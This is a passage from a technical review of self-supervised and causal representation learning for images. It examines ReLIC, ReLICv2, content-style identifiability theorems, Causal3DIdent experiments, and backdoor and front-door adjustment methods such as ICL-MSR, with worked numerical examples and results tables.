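The results for individual corruptions fit the idea that networks are robust to roughly the changes their augmentations cover. Mitrovic and colleagues also report a relative error measure, which first subtracts each network's errors on clean images. ReLIC without the target network scored 33 for brightness and 25 for contrast, both of which its training augmentations change, compared with 62 and 89 for the supervised network. It did worse than the supervised network on motion blur, scoring 123 compared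 with 107, even though its augmentations include a blur. That blur is the same in every direction, whereas a moving camera smears the image along one.

ImageNet-R includes renditions such as origami, which none of the augmentations can produce from a photograph, and the gain over BYOL on this dataset is only 0.8 points. Every self-supervised encoder had an error rate there at least 12 points higher than the supervised network's.

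Mitrovic and colleagues gave an Atari-playing agent a second encoder and trained that encoder with different self-supervised losses. The agent exceeded human scores on 51 of 57 games with ReLIC, compared with 49 each with SimCLR, BYOL and CURL, a contrastive method designed for such agents. An agent that received augmented frames but had no self-supervised loss did so on 34. These results suggest that ReLIC's features are useful outside photography, but they provide little evidence about shortcuts, because the agents played the same games in training and testing.

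### Deleting the background

In *Pushing the Limits of Self-Supervised ResNets*, Tomasev, Bica and colleagues (2022) added an augmentation that removes the background. Their method, ReLICv2, uses a network trained without labels to find the main object in an image. To train it, they applied several handcrafted methods to 2,500 ImageNet images to get rough outlines of the objects, refined the outlines, and trained the network on them. During pretraining, they used the network's outlines to delete the background from a small random share of the views. An encoder that ranks candidates by water changes its guesses when the water is deleted, and the KL term penalises the change.

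ReLICv2 also compares more views of each image, most of them large and two small. The small views often cut off part of the object, which should train the encoder not to depend on any single part. Tomasev and colleagues warn against using many small views, because different crops hide different parts, and an encoder trained to represent them all similarly may lose important features.

On ImageNet, a linear probe on ReLICv2's features reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for a supervised network of the same design. Deleting backgrounds contributed only modestly, raising accuracy from 74.8% to 75.3% in a version with two large views. By comparison, adding two small views to a version with four large ones raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

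The benefit should be larger when backgrounds are unusual. ObjectNet tests this with photographs of objects that people deliberately placed in odd settings and at odd angles. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. Accuracies in per cent were:

| Encoder | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 24.0 | 6.1 | 26.6 |
| BYOL | 23.0 | 8.0 | 23.0 |
| ReLIC | 23.8 | 9.1 | 23.8 |
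| ReLICv2 | 23.9 | 9.9 | 25.9 |

ReLICv2's largest gain over ReLIC was 2.1 points, on ObjectNet, as one would expect if it relied less on backgrounds. The extra views may account for some of this gain, and the supervised network still did slightly better.

The ImageNet-R column needs caution because the two ReLIC papers give different accuracies for the supervised network, 36.1% in the earlier paper and 24.0% in the later one, although they give the same accuracies for SimCLR, BYOL and ReLIC. ReLICv2 is level with the supervised baseline using the later figure, but 12 points behind it using the earlier one.

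Deleting the background also assumes that the conspicuous object is the content. This suits ImageNet, where the label usually names that object, but the resulting encoder would be of little use for classifying habitats. Tomasev and colleagues add that their method works poorly when the object and background have similar colours, as with a camouflaged hare.

### When matching views isolates content

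ReLIC's theorem describes what an invariant representation is useful for, but not whether training will find one that keeps all the content. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) had earlier come close to answering this. It assumes that the latent factors behind the images are spread evenly over a sphere, and that the factors of a second view cluster around those of the first in a particular bell-shaped distribution. An encoder that minimises InfoNCE then recovers the factors up to a rotation. In this model every factor can change slightly between views, so the factors are not divided into content and style.

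Von Kügelgen and colleagues introduce that division by assuming that some factors never change. Their theorem has five main assumptions:

1. A smooth function turns content $c$ and style $s$ into the image, and its inverse is smooth too, so the image determines both.
2. The factors are continuous, and almost every combination of values has a positive probability density.
3. Augmentation never changes the content.
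4. Each style factor has some chance of changing. When it does, it can move to any value in some neighbourhood of the old one.
5. The encoder's output has as many dimensions as the content, $n_c$.

The second assumption allows bird and background to be strongly but not perfectly correlated, so the theorem would not apply if waterbirds never appeared on land.

The encoder $g$ outputs $n_c$ numbers between 0 and 1, and training minimises

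$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|^2 - H(g(x))$$

where $x$ and $\tilde x$ are the two views. The entropy $H$ is highest, at zero, when the outputs spread evenly over their range. InfoNCE approaches a loss of this kind as the number of negatives grows.

Under these assumptions, every smooth encoder that minimises the loss block-identifies the content, meaning that $g(x)=h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. The output therefore contains all the information about the content and nothing else. If the content consists of a bird's body length and beak length, the encoder can output their sum and difference, suitably rescaled, because these determine both lengths. It cannot output a number that changes with the background while the bird stays the same.

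The proof has three steps:

1. An encoder with a loss of zero exists. It reads the content from the image, which the first assumption makes possible, and rescales it so that the outputs spread evenly. Zero is the lowest possible loss, so every other minimiser must also give both views the same output and spread its outputs evenly.
2. Suppose such a minimiser depended on a style factor somewhere. Because it is smooth, its output would then rise or fall steadily as that factor varied within a small neighbourhood. Augmentation moves the factor within that neighbourhood with positive probability, and the two views would get different outputs, which contradicts the first step.
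3. The output therefore depends only on the content. A smooth function that turns the content's distribution into an even spread must be one-to-one, by a result from Zimmermann and colleagues' paper, so no content is lost.

Whether training separates content from style depends on how large the loss is for an encoder that outputs style, as well as on which encoder minimizes the loss. Suppose content and style are one number each, independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the encoder has one output. An encoder that outputs the content has a loss of zero. If augmentation always redraws the style, an encoder that outputs the style has a loss of 1/6 ≈ 0.17, the average squared difference between two random draws. If augmentation redraws the style in only 1% of pairs, the theorem still applies, but the loss for outputting the style falls to about 0.0017, low enough that a real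 training run could easily stop there.

This result is compatible with Robinson and colleagues' proof that an encoder can discard a feature and still reach the lowest loss, because the two proofs use different numbers of output dimensions. In Robinson and colleagues' model, each feature alone can fill the output space, so the encoder has no room for all of them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give the output exactly enough dimensions for the content, so an encoder that left some of it out could not spread its outputs evenly. The right number is unknown in practice. In their simulations, an encoder with too few dimensions learned a mixture of the content factors, and one with too many used the extra dimensions for style.

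Their simulations used five content and five style factors. They measured how much of the variation in each block a regression could predict from the encoder's output, where 1 is perfect prediction:

| Simulated data | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Style always changes, all factors independent | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Each style factor changes 75% of the time | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| The same, with factors correlated within each block | 0.98 | 0.37 |
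| The same, with content also influencing style | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The 0.80 in the last row is not necessarily a failure, because when content influences style, the content partly predicts the style. A probe could guess the background in the naturalist's photographs correctly 82% of the time even if the encoder perfectly isolated the bird. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the encoder uses the background. A better test would be to change the background while keeping the bird.

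Block-identifiability also allows $h$ to be any smooth, invertible function, including one that a linear probe cannot undo, so the theorem does not guarantee good linear-probe accuracy even when all its assumptions hold. The theorem also does not cover every method. BYOL has no entropy term, and von Kügelgen and colleagues leave open whether it maximises entropy indirectly.

### Crops and colours in Causal3DIdent

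Rendered images allow a stricter test, because the experimenter can change the factors themselves as well as the finished picture. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' Causal3DIdent dataset has seven classes of object and ten further factors, including positions, rotations and hues. They trained SimCLR-style encoders on ordinary augmentations, and also on pairs in which they changed some factors and rendered the scene again. The class column gives accuracy as a fraction, and the others give the share of variation that a regression could predict:

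| Difference between views | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Image rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Scene rendered with new positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
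| Scene rendered with new hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The results on rendered scenes mostly agree with the theorem. When only positions changed, the encoder kept both the class and the background hue, as the theorem predicts. Crops also change position without changing the background hue, but with large crops the encoder kept the hue and mostly lost the class.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference. Augmentation can produce a picture that no setting of the eleven factors would. Colour distortion, for example, mixes colours in ways that changing a single hue cannot. These additional patterns may stay constant across views, and the encoder can then use them in place of the class. Augmentations also change several factors together, which may violate the fourth assumption. Finally, the theorem describes a perfect optimum with unlimited data.

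Adding augmentations does not always help. With small crops and colour distortion, the encoder discarded the background hue almost completely. When von Kügelgen and colleagues added image rotation, the encoder kept the hue again. They suggest that each augmentation has less effect when combined with others, and that crops and rotations both make the encoder more likely to use the background. Encoders trained with crops and colour distortion together still recognised the class best, which matches experience with ImageNet.

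### A background that survives every crop

A numerical example with the same loss helps explain the crop-only result. Suppose a bird's shape and its background colour are independent numbers, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the encoder has one output. Cropping is the only augmentation. Every crop shows some background, but only 80% show the bird.

An encoder that reads the background gives both views the same output, so its loss is zero. Suppose an encoder that reads the bird outputs an unrelated number between 0 and 1 when the bird is missing. Both crops show the bird in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. In the other 36%, the outputs have a mean squared difference of 1/6, so the loss is 0.36 / 6 = 0.06. Training therefore favours the background even if it never correlates with the bird.

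The theorem still holds here. Under this augmentation, the background is content and the bird is style. The designer was wrong to assume that cropping preserves the bird.

If colour distortion resamples the background's colour in each view, encoding the background gives a loss of 1/6 ≈ 0.17, while encoding the bird still gives 0.06, so training favours the bird. This is essentially what happened in Causal3DIdent, where backgrounds differ only in hue. Real water also has ripples, reflections and a horizon, which remain after a colour change, and an encoder that encodes the ripples again reaches a loss of zero. Combining crops with colour distortion can therefore work very well on rendered objects and still leave a waterbird's background available as a shortcut.

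Augmentation can also discard useful information. Large crops preserved 87% of the variation in the object's hue, but adding colour distortion reduced this to 28%. Much of what remained probably came from the class, because five of the seven classes in Causal3DIdent have a typical hue. A user who needed to know the colour of a particular object would have lost most of that information. Von Kügelgen and colleagues add that style can help with a task as long as the two stay correlated, so discarding it can hurt performance even when it really is style. They advise particular care in medical imaging.

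### Correcting the features after training

Retraining an encoder with more augmentations takes a lot of compute, and some shifts have no obvious augmentation. Yang, Li and Chen (2023), in *Stable and Causal Inference for Discriminative Self-supervised Deep Visual Representations*, instead correct the features of an already trained encoder. They trained several encoders on Causal3DIdent but withheld extreme values of eight factors, such as the object's rotation. For each test image, they found the five closest images in which one factor had moved to a withheld value, and recorded the worst result among the five. SimCLR's accuracy fell by about 20 points on this measure. Picking the worst of five exaggerates the problem, and the average gap between familiar and withheld values was fairly small.

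Their main correction is a linear layer trained on pairs of images, one ordinary and one shifted, to predict the difference between the two feature vectors. At test time they add the predicted difference to an image's features. Accuracy on shifted images rose from 83.3% to 88.9% for SimCLR and from 88.6% to 92.0% for BYOL.

For ObjectNet, the layer was trained on artificial pictures made by pasting objects onto backgrounds. Varying the backgrounds raised SimCLR's accuracy from 10.1% to 12.3%, and varying the textures raised it to 12.8%. Varying only the object's location had almost no effect. The gains are small, and they require the user to know which factor will shift and to have pairs that show it.

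A second correction keeps only the feature dimensions that matter most for recognising the correct class in the unshifted version of the same image. It is more useful for diagnosis than as a remedy, because a new photograph comes with neither the correct class nor an unshifted version. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that needing matched images limits their methods in realistic settings.

Their theory also contains a mistake. To explain why encoders ignore augmentations, they represent the encoder as an orthogonal matrix that maps the shift caused by an augmentation to zero. Orthogonal matrices preserve length, so they cannot map a nonzero shift to zero. That would require a non-orthogonal matrix that discards some directions. The linear layer still works without this argument, as an ordinary regression on pairs.

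### The limits of invariance

Even perfect invariance leaves much about a representation undetermined. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, consider a learner trained on images and a label from many environments. Each environment sets the latent causes of the label to different values. The goal is to find an encoder and a predictor that together do well in the worst environment.

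Suppose the label is $Z_1$ plus noise. One encoder outputs $(Z_1, Z_2)$, and its predictor uses the first number. Another outputs $(Z_1+Z_2, Z_2)$, and its predictor subtracts the second number from the first. Both pairs make identical predictions in every environment, so testing for invariance cannot show which encoder has found the real factors. The same is true for any invertible transformation of the factors, as long as the predictor undoes it. Bing and colleagues prove that requiring the predictor to be linear barely helps, because it constrains the transformation in only one direction.

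This is a problem for someone who wants to find the background in a finished representation and delete it. Bing and colleagues point out that it doesn't matter if the only goal is robust prediction, since the encoder and predictor together are still correct. Their setting also differs from view matching because environments provide different images, whereas augmentation provides two versions of the same image. Those paired versions allow von Kügelgen and colleagues to separate content from style as blocks, although the factors within the content block can still be scrambled.

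### Recovering individual factors

In October 2026, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, proved that an encoder can recover each factor separately without labels or reconstruction. They start from LeJEPA, a method that predicts one view's features from another's and pushes the features toward a standard Gaussian distribution. An earlier theorem covers a world whose factors are themselves independent standard Gaussians and change from one moment to the next by

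$$z^+ = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. The best possible encoder then recovers the factors up to a rotation. A Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle, so nothing in the distribution of the features can reveal which rotation is the right one.

DSReg instead relies on how the observations depend on the features. Suppose one factor affects pixels 1 and 2 and another affects only pixel 3, which makes three dependencies. After a 45-degree rotation, each feature mixes both factors and affects all three pixels, which makes six. DSReg chooses the rotation with the fewest dependencies. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers every factor, up to order and sign, if no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables and the effects of different factors don't cancel systematically. The method can start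 from a pretrained encoder, and they report that it improves the recovery of individual factors without making predictions worse.

If this worked on photographs, a designer could find the feature for the background and remove it, but the theory's conditions make that difficult. The theory assumes independent factors, which rules out the correlation between bird and background that creates the shortcut. The requirement of different footprints may also fail on raw pixels. If a bird can appear anywhere in the frame, its colour can affect every pixel, and so can the background's colour. The designer would also still have to decide which of the recovered factors to remove.

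A theorem about a constraint also doesn't show how well the constraint works in training. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (May 2026) describe most methods as combining a task, which determines what information the representation must preserve, with a constraint on the representation's structure. In ReLIC, the task is identifying the image and the constraint is the KL penalty. They combined several causal constraints with reconstruction, contrastive learning and masked prediction on CausalVerse, a benchmark for causal representation learning, and found that how much a constraint helped depended strongly on the task. They argue that research on causal representations has concentrated on constraints and given tasks too little attention.

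Tomasev and colleagues found that after a short training run of 100 epochs, ReLIC scored 61.1% on ImageNet and SimCLR scored 64.5%. When both methods also used background deletion and extra views, ReLICv2 led with 67.5% to SimCLR's 66.2%. The two methods differ in more than the penalty, but the comparison suggests that enforcing invariance helps mainly when the views vary in the right ways.

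## Backdoor adjustment inside contrastive learning

Backdoor adjustment estimates the effect of an intervention without performing it. Unlike augmentation, it reweights the data and leaves the images unchanged. Qiang and colleagues introduced it to contrastive training in 2022 with a method called interventional contrastive learning with a meta semantic regularizer (ICL-MSR).

### The criterion and the formula

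Suppose $X$ may affect $Y$. A backdoor path is a path between them that has an arrow into $X$, such as $X \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$. A set of variables $Z$ satisfies the backdoor criterion if it contains no effects of $X$, direct or indirect, and blocks every backdoor path. Holding a variable fixed blocks the paths that run through it, unless it is a collider. A collider blocks a path unless it or one of its effects is held fixed.

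If $Z$ meets the criterion, the effect of an intervention follows in three steps:

$$\begin{aligned}P(y\mid do(x)) &= \sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P(z\mid do(x))\\ &= \sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P(z)\\ &= \sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z)\end{aligned}$$

The first line splits the population by the value of $Z$. The second holds because setting $X$ cannot change $Z$. The third holds because no backdoor path is open once $Z$ is fixed, so cases that happen to have $X=x$ behave like cases where someone set $X$ to $x$.

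Ordinary conditioning gives $\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z\mid x)$. Only the weights differ.

For example, suppose two hospitals each supply 500 chest scans. Hospital A puts a metal token on 90% of its scans and hospital B on 10%. In A, 80% of the patients have pneumonia, and in B, 40% do, whether or not their scans have a token. Of the 500 scans with a token, 450 come from A and 50 from B, so conditioning on the token gives a pneumonia share of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. Backdoor adjustment estimates the share if all 1,000 scans were given a token. Each hospital supplies half of those scans, so the share is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. For scans without a token, conditioning gives 0.44 and adjustment gives 0.60. The adjusted share is the same with or without a token, which is correct because the token has no effect on pneumonia.

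The calculation has three requirements:

- **A correct graph.** The arithmetic works for any variable, and adjusting for the wrong one can create a bias, as haze did in the naturalist's photographs.
- **A measured confounder.** Backdoor adjustment handles observed confounders, as *Causal Distillation for Alleviating Performance Heterogeneity in Recommender Systems* (2024) puts it.
- **Overlap.** Every value of the cue has to occur at every value of the confounder. If B never used tokens, the data could not show how often its scans with tokens come from patients with pneumonia. If B had used a single token, the estimate would be 0.9 or 0.4, depending on that one patient.

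Adjusting for a rough measurement of the confounder removes less bias than one might expect. Suppose the hospital's name is missing and a program guesses it correctly 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the token or the disease. Adjusting for the guess gives 0.73 and removes only about a sixth of the bias. If the program is correct 95% of the time, the adjustment gives 0.66 and removes about 60% of the bias.

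### How ICL-MSR builds its confounder

Qiang and colleagues proposed ICL-MSR because of the COCO experiment, in which encoders trained on full images did worse when tested on the object's bounding box alone. They kept only images with a single object and counted everything inside the box as foreground. They argue that a background can help with classification, but that an encoder meant for many tasks, including detection and segmentation, should rely on the foreground. ICL-MSR is their attempt to train such an encoder on full images without using the boxes.

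The encoder's output consists of channels, each a small map of how strongly one kind of pattern appears across the image. Qiang and colleagues assume that each visual concept corresponds to a subset of channels. The method then works as follows:

1. A second network, the meta semantic regularizer, takes the unaugmented image and outputs $n$ lists of channel weights, $a_1,\dots,a_n$. Each list acts as a mask that emphasises some channels over others. Both views of the image share the same masks.
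2. For each mask, the method multiplies the positive's channels by the weights and computes the positive's share of the InfoNCE total. The anchor and the negatives stay unmasked.
3. It averages the $n$ shares, giving each a weight of $1/n$, and treats the result as the interventional probability.

With $u$ for the anchor's vector, $v_0$ for the positive's and $v_1,\dots,v_K$ for the negatives', the average is

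$$P_{do}=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{e^{s(u,\,a_t\odot v_0)/\tau}}{e^{s(u,\,a_t\odot v_0)/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s(u,v_k)/\tau}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel. The regulariser is $-\log P_{do}$, summed over anchors, and a coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight next to the ordinary contrastive loss.

Suppose the temperature is 0.5 and there are three negatives with similarity 0.1. If the masked positive has similarity 0.9 under one mask and 0.3 under another, its shares are 0.62 and 0.33. Their average is 0.48, and the regulariser is 0.74. If every mask gave all channels the same weight, the masks would not change any similarity, and the regulariser would duplicate the contrastive loss.

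Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the masks stay fixed while the encoder and projection head minimise the combined loss. In the second, the method computes a trial update to the encoder and adjusts the mask network to minimise the ordinary contrastive loss after that update. This requires differentiating through the update and is a form of meta-learning, in which one network learns settings that help another to learn. An extra term pushes the $n$ masks apart so that they do not all select the same channels.

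Neither stage uses any information about where the object ends and the background begins. Qiang and colleagues reason that the mask network will learn to find information shared by the two views, because only shared information can make them similar. They acknowledge that this shared information includes both foreground and background.

### Gains without a change of background

ICL-MSR improved linear-probe accuracy (in per cent) in nearly every comparison:

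| Dataset | Base method | Without ICL-MSR | With ICL-MSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 70.15 | 72.08 |
| ImageNet | SimCLR | 69.3 | 70.9 |
| ImageNet | BYOL | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| ImageNet | SwAV | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| STL-10 | SimCLR | 90.51 | 92.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 91.80 | 92.34 |

ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and STL-10 is a smaller collection derived from ImageNet. SwAV matches views through clusters. After fine-tuning on 1% of ImageNet's labels, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 48.3% to 50.7%. The figures don't include the variation between training runs, which matters for differences as small as SwAV's.

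None of these tests involves a distribution shift, even with fewer labels, because the training and test images come from the same collection. If backgrounds help to predict the class in both sets, an encoder that merely stopped using them would lose accuracy. A gain in accuracy therefore suggests better features, but not that the encoder relies less on the background.

The COCO experiment comes closer to testing that. Encoders trained on full images with ICL-MSR did about equally well on full images and on boxes, and did better on full images than encoders trained without it. The narrower gap is the best evidence for Qiang and colleagues' interpretation. But cropping an image to its box only removes most of the background. The experiment has no images in which the background points to the wrong class, which is when a shortcut does the most damage.

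Qiang and colleagues offer two reasons why most of the gains are below one point. Small images contain little background, so there is less to correct, and the method may be sensitive to the number of masks, which they set to six for most experiments to save computation. SimCLR's results fit the first reason. It gained 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on CIFAR-100, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and 1.5 on STL-10, whose images are 96 pixels wide. But ReSSL, another view-matching method, gained 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and only 0.6 on Tiny ImageNet, whose images are twice as wide.

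Qiang and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between the contrastive loss and the loss of a downstream classifier. The bound tightens as $\lambda$ grows because a stronger regulariser leaves fewer encoders to choose from, which would be true of many regularisers with no causal interpretation. The gap can also be small when both losses are large. On CIFAR-10, accuracy peaked at $\lambda=1$, although they tried values up to 1,000.

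### Are the masks values of the background?

In the hospital example, each scan has one confounder value, the hospital it came from, and "hospital A" means the same thing for every scan. In ICL-MSR, by contrast, every image gets all six masks. The mask network computes them separately for each image, so the third mask for one photograph may not necessarily pick out the same kind of feature as the third mask for the next.

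A mask selects part of a representation without changing what that part contains. If a mask selects the background channels of a photograph of a bird in front of a lake, those channels still represent a lake. Backdoor adjustment would combine evidence about the bird in front of water with evidence about the bird in front of land, and masking this photograph cannot provide the evidence about land.

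The uniform weights raise a similar problem. In the formula, $P(z)$ is the share of the population with the value $z$. If hospital A supplied 80% of the scans, its weight would be 0.8, and the adjusted probability would be 0.72 instead of 0.60. Masks that apply to every image have no population shares, so $1/n$ is a convention rather than an estimate of $P(z)$.

The masks do not favour the foreground either. Suppose one of two masks isolates the bird's channels and the other isolates the background's. Both enter the average in the same way, so swapping the bird and the background leaves the regulariser unchanged. It might encourage the encoder to use both, but not to favour the bird. The second training stage could favour one over the other, but it does so by lowering the contrastive loss, the same loss that led the encoder to use the background.

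Individual channels may also not correspond to concepts. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler, 2025) points out that pretraining determines features only up to an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation, because the next layer can undo it. A rotation can mix bird and background in every channel, and no mask can then separate them. However, ICL-MSR applies its masks during training, and rotating the features changes the masked loss. Training could therefore push different concepts into different channels, but the accuracy figures do not show whether it does.

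The graph and overlap requirements are not met either. The 2022 graph has an arrow from one view to the other that does not exist in SimCLR's procedure. If $X$ is the positive view and $Z$ its actual background, overlap fails because a view that shows water never occurs with land as its background. The formula appears complete only because every mask can be applied to every image. Only new images, such as birds pasted onto other scenes, could supply the missing combinations.

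ICL-MSR is therefore better described as a learned way of reweighting channels than as an estimate of a causal effect. It may still be useful, but it is unclear whether the causal part of its design contributes anything that other reweighting methods lack.

### Reweighting channels without a causal graph

*MetaMask* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2022) is a close relative of ICL-MSR from the same year, with several of the same authors. It learns a single mask over the feature dimensions, shared by all images. The mask is trained as in ICL-MSR, by lowering the contrastive loss after a trial update. MetaMask also adds the Barlow Twins loss, which pushes different dimensions to carry different information. Li, Qiang and colleagues call the harmful dimensions a "dimensional confounder", but explain in a footnote that they use "confounder" in its everyday sense, not as in structural causal models.

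The table compares how much the two methods improve the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image based on the labelled examples most similar to it. All the encoders use the same type of network.

| Dataset | ICL-MSR added to SimCLR | MetaMask added to Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.42 → 89.47 | 85.72 → 87.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.56 → 57.64 | 60.31 → 61.42 |
| STL-10 | 85.68 → 86.94 | 73.62 → 73.97 |

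MetaMask's gain is larger on CIFAR-10, almost the same on CIFAR-100 and smaller on STL-10. The base methods and training settings differ, so we cannot tell from these figures which method is better. They show that a mask that is not based on a causal graph can produce gains of similar size. Adding MetaMask to SimCLR gave a much larger gain of 4.3 points on CIFAR-10, but that version also includes the Barlow Twins loss, which accounts for an unknown part of the gain.

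Li, Qiang and colleagues also set random dimensions of a trained representation to zero, and some of these random masks improved accuracy. This is weak evidence that the removed dimensions were harmful, because a few of many random masks will improve accuracy by chance. A useful control for ICL-MSR would be to replace the learned masks with random ones, keep everything else the same, and test on misleading backgrounds. If the gains survived, the causal account would not be needed to explain them.

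Channel groups with uniform weights appeared earlier in few-shot learning, where a classifier learns new classes from a handful of examples. *Interventional Few-Shot Learning* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the knowledge in a pretrained network as the confounder. One version of its method divides 512 channels into the same eight groups of 64 for every image, makes a prediction from each group and averages the predictions with weights of 1/8. Another version uses the pretraining classes as the confounder's values.

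Yue and colleagues did test under a shift, pretraining on general object photographs and then classifying bird species. A linear classifier's accuracy rose from 42.3% to 45.1% with one example per species, and from 58.8% to 60.7% with five. They expected the larger gain with one example because they argue that confounding is worse when examples are few. But averaging several predictors also reduces random error, which is largest when examples are few, and this could explain the pattern equally well without confounders.

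### Learned and explicit stand-ins

Later work often learns a set of vectors and treats them as the confounder's values. *CausalVAD* (2026), on autonomous driving, learns a proxy because the confounder is hidden and high-dimensional. *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026) learns a "spurious dictionary" of $M$ entries from images of skin lesions and gives each entry a weight of $1/M$. The paper describes its backdoor path as running from the spurious factor through the image to the diagnosis, but a backdoor path between image and diagnosis would have to lead from the spurious factor to the diagnosis without passing through the image.

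*The Role of Graph-based MIL and Interventional Training* (2025) works with microscope slides of tissue. It groups features into clusters and uses each cluster's average as a value of the confounder. An attention mechanism then scales each average by its relevance to the slide. This partly undoes the adjustment, which is meant to replace weights that depend on $x$ with weights that do not. In all three cases, the result depends on how well the stand-in tracks the real confounder, and the hospital example shows how much bias remains with an 80% match.

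In *Explicit Modeling of Causal Factors and Confounders for Image Classification*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) object to learning confounders with so little guidance. Their method, EMCM, uses an object detector to cut training images into patches and groups similar patches into clusters. It then computes each cluster's purity, the share of patches that come from its most common class. EMCM treats patches in pure clusters as causal factors and those in mixed clusters as confounders. It uses front-door rather than backdoor adjustment to strengthen the causal factors, and subtracts features built from the mixed clusters from the whole image's features.

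On a dataset of 172 kinds of Chinese dishes, EMCM raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.5%, while the best of four earlier causal methods reached 89.4%. Adding patch features without a causal step gave 90.5%, about half of the gain. The experiments do not include a distribution shift. In one failure, the method gave less weight to the tofu that two dishes share, relied too much on the soup base, and predicted the wrong dish.

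Purity measures how well a patch predicts the class in the training data, so spurious features can have high purity. Waterbirds appear in 82% of the naturalist's photographs that contain water. A cluster of water patches would therefore have a purity of about 0.82, and EMCM would count water as a causal factor at any threshold up to that value. It would count plumage common to both kinds of bird as a confounder. The method also needs class labels, so it cannot correct an encoder during self-supervised pretraining.

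### When nobody has measured the confounder

Front-door adjustment can estimate an effect without measuring the confounder, if there is a suitable mediator, a variable $M$ through which $X$ affects $Y$. It has three conditions: $X$ affects $Y$ only through $M$, no open backdoor path links $X$ and $M$, and $X$ blocks every backdoor path between $M$ and $Y$. Then

$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_m P(m\mid x)\sum_{x'}P(y\mid m,x')\,P(x')$$

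The inner sum is a backdoor adjustment for the effect of $M$ on $Y$, with $X$ as the measured variable.

Suppose a drug works only by raising the level of a substance in the blood. Half of the patients have a mild illness, but nobody records which ones. Doctors give the drug to 90% of the mild cases and 10% of the severe ones. The level is high in 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones, whatever the severity. The recorded recovery rates are:

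| | High level | Low level |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 87% | 47% |
| Untreated | 63% | 23% |

Overall, 79% of treated patients recover, compared with 31% of untreated ones. Half of all patients take the drug, so the inner sum gives 75% for a high level and 35% for a low one. Giving everyone the drug would lead to a recovery rate of 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 35% = 67%, compared with 43% if nobody took it. The drug's real effect is therefore 24 percentage points, half the raw difference.

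For images, *Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation* (2022) proposes using the image's semantic features as the mediator and neural style transfer to help model the inner term. Finding features that contain everything relevant to the label and nothing else is difficult, and close to the original problem.

Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, prove that images and labels alone do not determine the effect of an image on its label. By adding assumptions about the network, they derive a front-door-type formula, though they note that their representation is not strictly a mediator. A classifier receives the representation of one image and small patches of another. The patches are meant to supply colour, texture and background, so that the classifier uses the representation mainly for shape. At test time, the method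 averages the predictions over patches from 256 random training images.

The first three rows below use frozen SimCLR features, and the last uses a pretrained ResNet-50. ImageNet-9 here has deliberately misleading backgrounds. Accuracies are in per cent, with the worst group for Waterbirds:

| Test | Ordinary classifier | New classifier, no averaging | New classifier, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
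| ImageNet-9 | 27.73 | 28.44 | 29.41 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.82 | 35.74 | 38.25 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.43 | 24.90 | 29.51 |
| Waterbirds | 52.0 | 71.6 | 77.9 |

These are real tests of distribution shift, and averaging helps in every row. On Waterbirds, however, about three-quarters of the gain comes from the new classifier, before any averaging. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch have no separate validation set, so Mao and colleagues report the best accuracy reached on the test images. They also assume that contrastive features keep all the causal information. Feature suppression contradicts this assumption, and averaging cannot recover information about the object if SimCLR has discarded it.

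Yu, Zhou and colleagues (*Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, 2026) apply a similar formula to BERT, a text encoder pretrained without labels. They compare the representation of a review before and after fine-tuning and train a component $C$ to capture what the two share. A second component, $\Phi$, summarises low-level features of the words. The final prediction uses the review's own $C$ and averages over values of $\Phi$ taken from other reviews.

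In one experiment, they inserted the name of a review site that matched the sentiment in 90% of the training reviews, and then lowered the match at test. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall:

| Method | 90% match | 50% match | 10% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.39 | 64.75 | 37.78 |
| Weight averaging | 91.26 | 69.63 | 47.41 |
| $C$ and $\Phi$, no adjustment | 89.98 | 52.66 | 15.05 |
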